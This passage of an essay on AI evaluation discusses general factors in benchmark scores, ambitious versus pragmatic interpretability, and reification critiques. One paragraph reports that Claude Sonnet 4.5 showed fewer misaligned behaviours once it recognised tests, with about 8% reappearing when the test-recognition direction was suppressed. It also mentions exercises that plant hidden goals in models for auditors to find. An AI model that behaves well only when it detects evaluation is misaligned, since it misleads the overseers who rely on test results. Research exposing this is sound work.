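Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, science and coding. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people, partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten benchmarks, one factor accounted for 75%.

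These results help predict scores, since a model that does well on most of the benchmarks will probably do well on a similar one. But they don't reveal a common mechanism, because a factor describes how models differ from one another, while a mechanism is something inside one model. If every model consisted of five separate modules, one for each benchmark, and companies with more computing power improved all five, the scores would be closely correlated even though no model used the same part for two benchmarks.

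Models also learn from much of the same text, and developers try to raise scores on the same well-known tests. Krakauer therefore distinguishes a statistical general factor from a mechanistic one. He also warns that his samples are small.

He looks for evidence of mechanisms in the scores that remain after removing the general factor. Most of the correlations between these scores were negative, averaging −0.24, which he interprets as a sign of specialisation hidden by the general factor. However, the subtraction itself would produce nearly this result. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so once it is removed, a model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. If one is high, the others must be lower on average. For five benchmarks that vary equally, this alone gives an average correlation of −0.25.

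Scores on competition maths and hard science questions were still correlated (0.59), as were scores on school maths and coding (0.53). These groupings may reflect different kinds of computation, but they could equally reflect which skills developers chose to train. The correlation between competition maths and science was also much weaker among models from mid-2024 than among earlier ones.

The number of factors found depends on the tests used. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three correlated factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity and found one factor that accounted for 81.5% of the variation. Removing the variation that a measure of reasoning could predict reduced this share only to 76.8%.

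Almost any group of related tests will probably produce a common factor, whether or not the tests share a mechanism. The alternative, that every common factor comes from a common mechanism, is less likely because models would then need one general mechanism for creativity and another for the benchmarks in Krakauer's study. Finding a mechanism requires experiments inside a model, such as disabling the same parts during several unrelated tasks. These experiments also need careful controls, because circuits made of whole components overlap for reasons that have little to do with reasoning.

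### What interpretability should aim for

Researchers disagree about whether to keep looking for complete explanations of models. The most ambitious goal is full reverse-engineering, which would identify every mechanism in a model and how the mechanisms work together. In principle, this would be the best way to find a capability that behavioural tests miss, because it would identify the mechanism even if no one had thought of a task that used it.

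Such a catalogue of mechanisms would not list the model's abilities, just as a complete diagram of a computer doesn't list the programs it can run. A model that writes out its steps can combine its mechanisms in a huge number of ways, so evaluators would also need a theory of those combinations.

A leading team has also stopped pursuing this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind explain that they were disappointed by progress on full reverse-engineering, both their own and other people's. They mention superposition that extends across layers, backup mechanisms that confound interventions, and the growing role of long written reasoning and outside tools. They call the ambitious approach one bet among several and don't claim that it is useless.

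They propose judging methods by their performance on *proxy tasks*, measurable problems that resemble the ones safety researchers ultimately want to solve. Their main example is Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers derived a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood the model only partially, but well enough to show that the original result was misleading.

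On this approach, an evaluator doesn't have to locate a general capability. A measure such as circuit loading would be worth using if it predicted success on new tasks better than measures that take less work, even if no one could explain the whole circuit. Researchers could also train a model to show an ability only under certain conditions, then ask a separate team to find the ability without being told what it is. Google DeepMind describe a similar exercise with hidden goals.

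Such an exercise is limited because researchers must already know the right answer. A method that finds abilities they have planted might miss those that form naturally in training. The Sonnet 4.5 example also concerns a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. Subtracting a direction can expose suppressed behaviour, but it may not reveal an ability the model has never used.

Critics of the pragmatic approach think it could also lead researchers to neglect understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned theirs around later uses. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that don't look inside the model, so work survives by scoring well, even if other work would explain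 more.

De Varda and colleagues' comparison shows how this could happen. Answer entropy took fewer resources to measure than circuit loading and was at least as accurate, so a team that cared only about prediction might have stopped there. That team would not have learned that success in a new format is associated with using the circuit for digits. But nobody has yet shown that knowing this helps an evaluator find an ability that entropy would miss.

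A more fundamental criticism is that researchers are looking for things that don't exist. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, accuse interpretability researchers of reification, which means treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. They compare the field to early research on intelligence. Following the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, they argue that Spearman mistook a statistical summary of test scores for a real property of the mind. They point out that anyone can extract a main factor from any set of measurements, even one that combines oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers.

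The criticism is fair when someone treats a benchmark factor as a general reasoner inside the model. But unrelated measurements would not normally produce a factor that accounts for 90% of the variation. With five unrelated benchmarks, the main factor would account for more than a fifth only by chance. The correlations between benchmarks are real and need an explanation, but a single mechanism is only one possible explanation.

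The charge also applies to some research on models' internals. A plot of waves or a successful probe can make an abstraction look like a working part, as the unused bigram prediction shows. Interventions are harder to dismiss. After Feucht and colleagues copied in a sum from an addition problem, they could often predict which month the model would name. There would have been little reason to expect this if the shared sum were only a convenient description. The experiment doesn't justify calling the sum part of a "general reasoning ability", which is a much broader abstraction that no comparable test supports.

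Weatherby and colleagues also note that researchers at different laboratories don't agree on what internal representations are or how to find them. If that disagreement can't be resolved, evaluators would do better to run more varied behavioural tests than to search for hidden abilities. They would then have to accept errors like the first verdict on the taxi model, which researchers corrected by looking inside the model, using the real map as a guide.
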